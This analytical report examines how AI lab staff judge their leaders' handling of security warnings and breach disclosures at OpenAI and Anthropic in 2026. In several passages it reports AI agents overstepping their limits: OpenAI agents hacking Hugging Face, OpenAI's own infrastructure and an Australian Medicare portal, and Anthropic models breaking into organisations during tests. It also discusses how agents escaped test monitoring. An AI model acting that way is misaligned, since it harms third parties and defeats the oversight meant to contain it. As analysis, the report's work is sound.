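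Infobae argues that each lab is effectively two companies. One builds models and guards them closely, while the other pays salaries and chats on Slack, using ordinary business software. On this view, the recent intruders all entered through the second company and never reached the first. That fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, where Hacktron reached the code store. Even at Anthropic the separation is incomplete, because employees discussed advanced models in the Slack messages that Cathedral reached. Pedhapati asked why OpenAI was using Slack "to build your nuclear Manhattan projects". Coxon made much the same complaint when he left Anthropic in September, a month before Cathedral's report became public.

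Anthropic's staff could have read about other lapses that year. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left documents in an unsecured data store, including some about an unreleased model that Anthropic described as its most capable so far. Anthropic said the documents were early drafts of material for publication and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. In April, according to Fortune (2026), the company was investigating a report that outsiders had used a supplier's systems to gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to about 40 companies. The two incidents are poor evidence about how Anthropic guards its model weights, though an engineer could reasonably take them as a sign of carelessness outside its core systems.

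### Interviews across several labs

Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a March 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, in TIME). Gladstone wrote that many technical staff privately considered the security at many labs "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", meaning a long effort to steal the lab's secrets. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

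Gladstone's statement is vague and now more than two years old. The staff excerpts that Gladstone shared don't name the speakers or their labs, so nobody can use them to compare Google DeepMind with Meta. "Many" could mean a dozen people or most of the staff. Resisting a sophisticated attacker is also a demanding test. RAND thought in the same year that no lab could yet withstand the most capable states, so an engineer could agree with the statement and still think that her leaders were doing a good job.

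For their April 2025 report, Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading labs. Several researchers told them that security had improved somewhat in the past year but remained completely inadequate against attacks by states. Former insiders blamed a culture that favoured speed. Harris and Harris want the government much more involved in protecting AI research, and alarming testimony helps their case. One reason to believe the reported improvement is that it doesn't help them make that case.

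The insiders Gladstone interviewed were less reliable on matters they could not easily see. They said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but the International AI Safety Report found no confirmed case. The insiders may have known of secret cases, but an ordinary researcher would have had no way to observe one.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone told The Washington Times (2024) another second-hand story. According to one insider, a security official at a lab told an AI worker that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled its own. This is bad reasoning, because anyone who stole the lab's technology would have good reason to hide it. If the story is accurate, the worker learned something important about the lab's security without seeing any of its defences.

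Readers can easily count the same complaint twice. One researcher told Gladstone about a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to Reuters' sources. Gladstone did not name the researcher's lab, but the wording is so similar that the joke may also have come from OpenAI.

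Less evidence is available about the other labs, and Perrigo's list of companies does not include xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety record, told The New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have had "very bad security" and that other AI companies were not much better. He knows those companies from the outside, so his remark is weak evidence of what their staff think.

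### How good the evidence is

Anonymous sources are much better evidence of how a lab stores its code than of how many employees object. The claim that OpenAI kept most of its code in one widely accessible store is well supported. Five people described it to Reuters, employees could see it for themselves, and OpenAI's reply was about what the store left out. It is much less clear how many employees think the arrangement was reckless, because contented people have little reason to contact a reporter.

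Suppose that one employee in ten at a lab is unhappy with its security, and that unhappy employees are 100 times as likely as the others to talk to a journalist. (These numbers are also invented.) The share of unhappy people among those who talk is then:

(0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 92%

If half the staff were unhappy, the share would be 99%. A journalist who found five sources would probably hear five complaints whether the critics were a tenth of the staff or half, so the complaints are almost no help in telling which is true.

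Some worried employees never talk to journalists. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of the people who confided in Gladstone had considered going public but thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions. Press reports may therefore miss serious concerns, though they may also exaggerate how common such concerns are.

Even an employee with no grievance sees an unrepresentative part of her lab's security. She notices when she can open a file she doesn't need, but she may know little about monitoring, which often works better if few people know the details. An Anthropic researcher would have known which Slack channels she could read, but probably not that the company could spot part of an intrusion through a supplier's software. Security teams also receive threat intelligence (information about who is attacking and how) that they often cannot share widely. A lab might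 leave a data store fairly open because it watches it closely, which would look like neglect to most of its engineers.

Leaders should not get too much credit for defences that staff cannot see, because failures can be hidden too. If prosecutors are right, nobody noticed Alfozan's recordings for weeks. Anthropic detected some of Cathedral's activity, but the agents reached salaries and transcripts before the company shut them out.

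Employees can see a lab's defences more easily than its leaders' motives. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the threat but did not care, because nobody would fire them for bad security, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. He added that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Many judgements about leaders' priorities, including favourable ones, are probably guesses too. They deserve more weight if the speaker saw a leader turn down a specific request. Two employees say OpenAI's executives did this in 2026, when the employees emailed them about poor monitoring of model tests.

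A representative survey would show how common these views are. An outside body would have to draw names at random from each lab's full staff list, so that satisfied and dissatisfied staff were equally likely to be invited. If nearly everyone invited replied, 400 answers from one lab would give a result within about five percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. If mostly unhappy people replied, the survey would have the same bias as the press reports.

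Survey questions would have to separate what employees have seen from what they infer. An employee can say whether she could open code or research notes last month for a project she doesn't work on, whether anyone reviewed her last change to an internal tool, and how long her lab took to fix the last flaw she reported. Questions of opinion should name the attacker, because a lab may be able to stop a dishonest employee but not a major state. They should also ask separately whether leaders could protect the company and whether those leaders would delay a release to do it.

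The survey would need to report security staff's answers separately, because they know about monitoring that their colleagues don't. Respondents would need to trust that their employer could not identify them, and anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. The labs could fairly object to publishing results team by team, since a list of the teams with the loosest access controls would be useful to a spy.

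## What happens when an employee warns management

An employee who finds a weakness in her lab's security can rarely fix it alone. She has to decide whether to report it, find someone with the authority to act, and convince that person the fix is worth making. She may never learn what that person did about it. She can lose trust in her leaders at any of these stages, but the best-documented complaints from OpenAI are about what leaders decided after a warning reached them.

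### Deciding whether to report a weakness

Many people can know about a flaw without anyone reporting it. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that testers had described one serious flaw on Slack. Each colleague who read about it could assume that somebody else had told the security team, or that the team knew and had accepted the risk.

An employee who wants to be sure has to ask, which takes working time, may annoy the colleague who built the tool, and may give her a reputation for holding up releases. The company gets most of the benefit if she is right, but she bears most of the embarrassment if she is wrong.

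Management researchers call it "employee voice" when staff raise problems or ideas with people who could act on them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of damaging their reputation, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small, and the 85% includes people who remembered only one occasion in their whole career, so the study doesn't show that people suppress most of their warnings.

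Managers seem to affect whether employees speak up. James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain for *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). Employees who thought their manager was open to ideas spoke up more, even after allowing for differences in personality and job satisfaction, and the link was strongest among the best performers. Whether employees felt safe speaking up largely explained the link. But a survey can't rule out that speaking up leads employees to see their managers as open, and restaurants are very different workplaces from AI labs.

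A lab would learn little from asking its staff whether they would report a flaw. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005). The personal and workplace characteristics they examined were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did.

Some of the evidence on openness at OpenAI is favourable, and it comes from people the company dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. Former employees in a dispute with the company have little reason to flatter it, although the praise helps their argument that OpenAI is now losing something valuable. All three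 worked on safety, where disagreeing was part of the job, and an engineer on a product team may have found it harder to disagree.

They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is less risky than sending the president a critical email alone. But a petition is no use for reporting a specific vulnerability, because publicising it before it is fixed helps attackers.

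### Finding someone with authority

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a New York Times article carried by DT Next that the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues. A channel helps only if reports reach someone who can assign engineers or delay a launch, and the person who best understands a flaw often can't do either. Patrick Wardle's bug report made progress only after he wrote to friends at the company and to its security chief. An employee with friends among the executives has the same advantage over a new colleague with an equally good warning.

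Companies disagree about where to put the people who assess risks. OpenAI split up the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and moved that work into the teams that build the systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the case for the change is that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while analysts who sit beside the engineers can get things fixed. But those analysts may report to a manager whose success depends on launching on time. Employees will trust the new arrangement more if analysts can appeal to someone outside the team when that manager overrules them.

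OpenAI's board oversees its executives. The board's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, joined the board and the committee in June 2024, according to OpenAI (2024).

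The board is therefore probably better able to understand a warning about foreign spies than it was before ChatGPT. But the power to halt a release works better against a dangerous model than against careless storage of code. If an engineer complains that too many people can read the monorepo, the committee has no obvious release to halt.

### The warnings before ChatGPT

The earliest warnings Reuters described, made before ChatGPT came out, reached people with authority. Five people whose accounts NDTV carried said the employees had argued that the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about its technology fairly easily.

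Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. That is a judgement about motive, and the published account doesn't report what the staff asked for or how the leaders answered. A leader who turns down an expensive request from a worried engineer may simply think the risk is small. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, heavy defences against states might have looked premature. Altman could not easily make that argument, though, if he was already invoking America's adversaries when he spoke to staff, as Hao describes.

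The continued complaints matter more than any single refusal. Reuters refers to years of employee complaints to leadership about internal vulnerabilities. Leaders may have good reason to refuse once, but those who hear much the same worry year after year have had plenty of chances to fix the problem or explain why they won't. OpenAI did eventually restrict access to sensitive work, so its leaders accepted at least some of the warnings, but staff could reasonably ask why it took so long.

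Reuters asked OpenAI about the view that management had not acted on these concerns. Spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and states, and called that protection "a matter of national importance". In her quoted answer, she did not say what leaders did with the early warnings.

### The 2026 emails

The evidence from 2026 is better because part of it is in writing. Two employees emailed OpenAI executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw messages from the exchange. The employees, who spoke anonymously, added that the company introduced no further security protocols. Months after the warning, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

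The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives did reply to the employees, so "ignored" is only partly accurate. The executives reportedly said there was no time, and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough or that the employees had misunderstood it. The full messages may contain other arguments, but this reply reveals more than silence would have, because it gives a specific reason for refusing a specific request. Most complaints about leaders' priorities lack that kind of evidence.

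It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The published account does not show that the agents escaped from the tests the employees had worried about, or that the monitoring those employees wanted would have caught the escape in time. The emails were also about monitoring models, and OpenAI could do that well while leaving its research open to spies.

In the same article, two OpenAI employees said that workers had raised concerns about model tests for months, and staff also asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, leaders dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Pusateri answered that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

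Employees could also compare the executives' answer with an earlier public statement. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI, left the company and wrote that it should spend much more of its effort on security and monitoring, among other things. OpenAI's leaders responded that they did not yet know when more capable models would reach their safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

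The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The leaders had accepted delay if a model fell short of the safety bar, but not whenever an employee asked for more monitoring. Still, an employee who remembered the promise could easily think the 2026 reply broke it, and would then doubt the leaders' integrity as well as their competence.

Brockman has given a different explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how good its models were at hacking, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If the executives thought the models were harmless, their refusal was a mistake about risk rather than a deliberate choice of speed over safety. Both explanations may be partly true, since a company that rushes its tests has less time to find out what its models can do.

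Leaders did accept delays later in the year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a statement quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had temporarily slowed some training "to strengthen security and monitoring", and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. In late September OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. The decision came only after a public attack had made such warnings much harder to refuse, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a warning without such an attack.

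A warning can also stall because someone would rather not investigate. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays claims, reported by Reuters, that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an inquiry into an earlier incident. OpenAI said the claims were false. They are too little evidence to judge the lawyers by, but an employee who believed them would have less reason to report the next incident.

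### Why staff and leaders can disagree without a mistake

DePue says AI leaders put speed before security. Even leaders who estimate every risk correctly may do this if a delay hurts the company while a theft mostly hurts the country, so the behavior is not necessarily a sign of bad character.

In a hypothetical example, a security control would delay a model at a cost of $600 million and cut the chance of a serious theft by five percentage points. The control is worth having if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss from a theft, exceeds the cost of the delay.

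If a theft would cost the company $5 billion:

0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million

The company would spend $600 million to save $250 million, so its leaders decline. If the same theft would cost the country $50 billion, through lost technological advantage and harm done with the stolen model:

0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion

For the country, the control is worth about four times what it costs. An engineer who counts the country's losses will want it, but an executive who counts the company's will not, even though they agree on every number. More evidence about spies may therefore not settle their argument.

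The company would accept the control if a theft cost it more than $12 billion, which is $600 million divided by 0.05. Bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators can raise the company's loss towards that figure. This may be partly why OpenAI accepted delays after the summer of 2026 that its executives had resisted before. A government could get the same result by paying at least $350 million of the control's cost, or by making labs liable for more of the damage from a theft.

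Competition also raises the cost of delay. Suppose $500 million of the $600 million is sales the company would lose to rivals who did not wait. If every lab adopted the control at once, each would lose only the other $100 million, and the company's own saving of $250 million would justify the control. In the same statement, Pachocki called for ways for labs and countries to coordinate. A lab's leaders could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to go first, and their staff might find it hard to tell whether they cared.

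The leaders may have a good reply. A delay can hurt the country too, if it lets a hostile state catch up. If that harm came to $3 billion, it would exceed the $2.5 billion the control saves, and the control would be a net loss for the country as well. The engineer may also overestimate how well the control works. If it cut the chance of theft by one percentage point instead of five, the country would gain $500 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. An executive who gave his own estimates of these numbers, instead of just saying "We have to release on time," would let the engineer see whether they disagreed about the facts or about whose losses should count.

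Staff have interests of their own. Reuters noted that extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. Employees who own shares would lose money from a delay, as their leaders would, so their requests for one are a little more credible. They may also have most of their careers ahead of them and face risks from foreign intelligence services that the company's accounts would not fully show.

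### Hearing back, or giving up

Even a good decision does little for an employee's trust in management if nobody tells her about it. If the security team quietly fixes the vulnerability she reported, to avoid drawing attention to it, she hears nothing, just as she would if nobody had read her email.

A simple model shows how quickly this can discourage her. Suppose she begins with no idea how her leaders treat warnings. A standard rule for estimating a chance from little evidence is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts:

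Estimated chance of action = (warnings acted on + 1) / (warnings made + 2)

Before her first warning, she estimates a 1/2 chance that it will succeed. Her estimate falls to 1/3 after one warning with no visible result, and to 1/4 after two. If she thinks a warning is worth the trouble only when it has at least a 30% chance of success, she stops after the second. But suppose her leaders had acted on one of the two without telling her. Had she known, her estimate would have been 2/4, or 50%, and she would have continued. Once she stops, she no longer learns how leaders respond, so new leaders who handle other people's warnings well won't persuade her to start again if they do so quietly.

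Research on why employees speak up suggests that this loss of hope matters separately from fear. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, combined the results of earlier studies. It found that speaking up was more closely tied to how much influence people thought they had, while holding back information was more closely tied to how safe they felt. Most such studies rely on questionnaires, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Still, a lab that never visibly acts on warnings can probably expect to hear fewer of them, even if it never punishes anyone for giving one.

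Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself left OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most work, had left by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that he described them as individually giving up. He was speaking about other people's motives, and some may have left for better offers.

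David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped to draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in autumn 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed it was moving. OpenAI replied in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson complained about safety in general and did not accuse the company of being careless about spies.

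Departures like these also make warnings harder to interpret. The people who leave in frustration are often the most likely to object, so a lab can receive fewer warnings without becoming more secure. An executive who saw fewer warnings might conclude in good faith that security had improved.

### Judging leaders by the warnings that came true

Journalists have almost no reason to write about a warning unless a disaster followed it. This makes the public record unfair to leaders, who have to decide how to respond before anyone knows which warnings are right.

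In an invented example, employees at each of two labs raise 200 warnings in a year. One lab's leaders act on 150 and the other's act on 20. At each lab, two of the rejected warnings publicly prove correct. Newspapers could run the same two stories about each lab, even though the first lab's leaders acted on far more warnings. Those leaders also get no credit for the breaches they prevented, because nobody can identify the thefts that would have happened.

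No lab has published how many security warnings its staff raised, how many its leaders acted on, or how many proved mistaken. OpenAI does publish such figures for outsiders who apply for its cybersecurity grants. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) states that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28. Labs could publish similar totals for employees' warnings without revealing any vulnerabilities. Without those totals, nobody outside a lab can tell whether the refusals reported in the press are typical.

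People can also judge leaders too favorably in hindsight. If a spy's theft goes undetected, the employee who predicted it looks like an alarmist.

The employees sent the 2026 emails before the attack, and the Times saw them, so nobody had to rely on someone's memory of having predicted it. But the emails don't show how many other warnings the same executives were handling, or how many of those were wrong.

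Staff can judge a refusal more fairly by what leaders knew when they made it. Suppose a warning has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, but a $10 million fix would prevent a $500 million loss if it is. The fix is worth $50 million on average, so leaders should pay for it even though the warning will probably prove false. Leaders can also be right to reject an expensive control even if they later suffer a breach it would have stopped. To tell a bad decision from bad luck, staff would need to know how large their leaders thought the risk was, what the fix would have cost, and why they refused. The reported answer in the 2026 exchange included only the reason for refusing.

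## How leaders tell staff and the public about breaches

After a breach, leaders must decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Employees are well placed to judge these decisions because they often hear of a breach before the public does and can compare what their leaders told them with what the company told outsiders. OpenAI's staff could make that comparison for more than a year after a hacker got into the company's messaging system.

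### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its models. Two people described the incident anonymously to The New York Times, whose article ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. In 2026, Reuters reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, in an article NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

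OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That makes the breach sound smaller, but it also supports an old complaint. If those channels contained details of GPT-4, anyone who took over a single employee's account could read them.

OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board that month, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement. The public found out from the Times on 4 July 2024. Morris (2024) confirms the date in *Security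 issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*.

The point about customers has some merit, because people whose information was stolen have the most urgent need to know about a theft. The belief about the hacker is harder to rely on, because a private hacker can work for an intelligence service or sell what he took. The executives may have had good evidence for their belief, but the FBI could have checked it against intelligence that no company has.

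Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. OpenAI's leaders could sincerely have thought the same about GPT-4 a year earlier.

Some employees were nevertheless afraid that China could steal OpenAI's technology. They could fear this without thinking that the hacker was Chinese, because a state can do whatever a lone hacker can, and can also pay specialists for years or threaten an employee's family. Defences that failed against one person would probably fail against a government. This argument is strong for the messaging system but weaker for the model weights. The hacker didn't get into the systems that held the models, perhaps because they were better guarded or because the hacker never tried.

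After the breach, Aschenbrenner made the case about China in a memo to the board. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

The all-hands meeting counts in the leaders' favour, because employees heard about the breach from them and not from a newspaper. But employees also learned that OpenAI would not tell the public about a theft if no customer lost data, so they could no longer assume there had been no breaches just because none had been publicly reported.

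### Disclosures in 2026

OpenAI was much quicker to admit that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It said so in a blog post the next day, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could at most have hidden its own part in it, which makes this an easier test of its candour than a breach that only the company knows about.

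OpenAI also allowed outsiders to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published reports on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own, Fortune reported that month. METR wrote that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. With such reports, staff don't have to rely only on what their employer chooses to publish, though outside investigators still depend on the company for access. Employees also need to know what they may safely tell investigators. That became less clear after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with METR, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

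In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman disclosed that the agents had penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Although the post also recommends OpenAI's security products, he admitted plainly enough that the company had underestimated its models' hacking skills.

#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible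 for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was sensible, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email, with help from its own penetration testers. OpenAI could have sent the agency an unconfirmed warning in August and worked with it to check the facts. The agency left the portal online until 15 September because it did not know about the vulnerability.

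The Australian government caused some of the later delay. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed. The government announced the breach on 24 September, the day Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents the week before, and it may have left this one out because it was still talking to Services Australia.

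By then OpenAI had promised to report incidents publicly within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August. It would be unfair to hold OpenAI to a promise it made later, but employees can use it to judge the next disclosure. OpenAI decides when an incident is "ready", so they will need to watch how it uses that word.

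#### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In early September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. It's unclear when Anthropic discovered the break-ins. If it found them in July, it told the public promptly, but if it had known since April, it waited about three months or more. By comparison, OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, six weeks before the public announcement.

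| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to staff | Notice to those affected | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of OpenAI's messaging systems | Early 2023 | Unknown | April 2023 | None known; the hacker took no customer or partner data | 4 July 2024, by The New York Times |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown; Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July | 21 July, by OpenAI |
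| OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic models' break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early September 2026, by Anthropic |
| Recording device at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | About 30 September | Unknown | Unknown | 13 October, by the Justice Department and OpenAI |

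The 2023 hack is the only one of these incidents with a public date for when the company told its staff. The companies may well have told employees promptly about the others, but without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the labs have become more or less open with their staff since 2023.

### Good reasons for silence

Leaders can be justified in telling almost nobody about a breach during an active investigation, because the suspect may be an employee who would hear any announcement to staff. This reason for secrecy ends once investigators have made an arrest or secured the evidence. It doesn't justify keeping the breach from the board or the FBI, which may need to investigate.

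Leaders may also worry that news of a breach would show other attackers where to look. They can usually avoid this by announcing the breach but withholding the technical details until engineers have fixed the weakness. Keeping the whole incident secret is justified only if the bare fact of a breach would reveal the weakness, and then only until it is fixed, which will normally take days or weeks.

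Legal duties mostly restrict what leaders can say. A company may have to avoid naming a suspect, publishing personal data or discussing sealed court papers, but it can often still tell staff that something happened and when it expects to say more. Data-breach laws, however, generally require companies to disclose the theft of people's personal information.

None of these is among OpenAI's reported reasons for staying silent in 2023. The executives argued that they had no need to tell the public or the FBI, not that telling them would do harm. An announcement might have attracted more hackers, but the Times did not report that anyone argued this. Without that argument, 15 months of public silence is hard to justify, though the executives were right to tell staff.

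The recording device is a better case for silence. OpenAI found it on about 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He appeared in court on 13 October, the day the Justice Department announced the arrest, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). An announcement on 1 October would have warned him. He might have stayed away from the room on 5 October, when a camera allegedly filmed him there, or left the country early.

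The investigation justifies the nine-day wait before the arrest. The other four days included a weekend and a federal holiday, so waiting 13 days to tell the public seems reasonable.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI told the right people inside the company. Anyone who had spoken in that room had an interest in knowing that someone might have recorded them. OpenAI could have warned a few executives in confidence without alerting the suspect, and perhaps it did. After the arrest, it had much less reason to withhold the news from staff, unless investigators were looking for accomplices.

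OpenAI said in a public statement, which Engadget reproduced, that the device had been planted a few days before it was discovered. Prosecutors later told the court that they had found recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September. The statement may have been accurate about the device but still led employees to underestimate how much had been recorded. It was reasonable for OpenAI to publish what it knew in October, but if the prosecutors are right, it should correct that impression for staff.

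### Apologies, denials and trust

The effect of an apology depends partly on what people think went wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested this by asking 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter told the applicant about an accusation from her last job, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains.

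Some students heard that the applicant had broken the tax rules because she did not know them, a competence failure. Others heard that she had broken them on purpose, an integrity failure. She then either took responsibility and apologised, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

When the accusation concerned competence, the applicant got an average integrity rating of 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When it concerned integrity, she got 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people expect even a capable person to make mistakes but think an honest person never cheats, so an apology for a single act of cheating confirms that the applicant is dishonest. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people weigh a breach of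 integrity more heavily than any later repentance.

In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board. It either cleared the applicant or found her guilty. These are the average ratings from students who read that she was guilty:

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity | Competence | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax rules | Apology | 4.60 | 4.30 | 4.21 |
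| Did not know the tax rules | Denial | 2.62 | 4.10 | 2.85 |
| Cheated on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 5.78 | 4.07 |
| Cheated on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 5.11 | 2.82 |

An applicant who falsely denied an honest mistake got an integrity rating of 2.62, nearly identical to the rating for an applicant who admitted cheating. Her competence rating hardly changed. By lying, she turned a failure of competence into a failure of integrity, and a company that hides a breach risks doing the same.

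Later studies support part of this pattern. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared declining to comment with apology and denial. It found silence a poor response to both kinds of accusation, because it neither clears the accused of dishonesty nor promises improvement after a mistake. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli and colleagues, 2017) tested responses to a corruption accusation against a company and found that denial worked better than apology, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. Another team studied news coverage of real companies in the week after they responded to a crisis. One of its members argued in ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) that an apology can make matters worse because it admits guilt.

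Some of these results would encourage leaders to lie if taken as advice. On most measures, students in the experiment by Kim and colleagues punished a false denial of cheating only slightly more than a confession. The researchers noticed this problem and urged managers to give people stronger reasons to be honest. Denial is also riskier at an AI lab than in the experiment, because employees may have emails that disprove it.

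The experiments are only a rough guide to how employees react. The students judged a stranger from a video, whereas employees may have worked under their leaders for years. Late disclosure also differs somewhat from denial. OpenAI's employees had known about the 2023 hack since April of that year when the Times article appeared, and no one has reported that their leaders lied to them about it. An employee could still doubt those leaders' integrity if she thought they should have told the FBI.

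The Medicare case fits the experiments better. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact of the break-in "relatively minor". But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it and called the way it did so unacceptable. The delay gave him a second complaint, which better security on the portal would not have resolved. The delay may itself have been a competence failure, if OpenAI had too few people to check all the incidents its review found. OpenAI could support that explanation by saying who was working on the Medicare incident between 12 August and 10 September.

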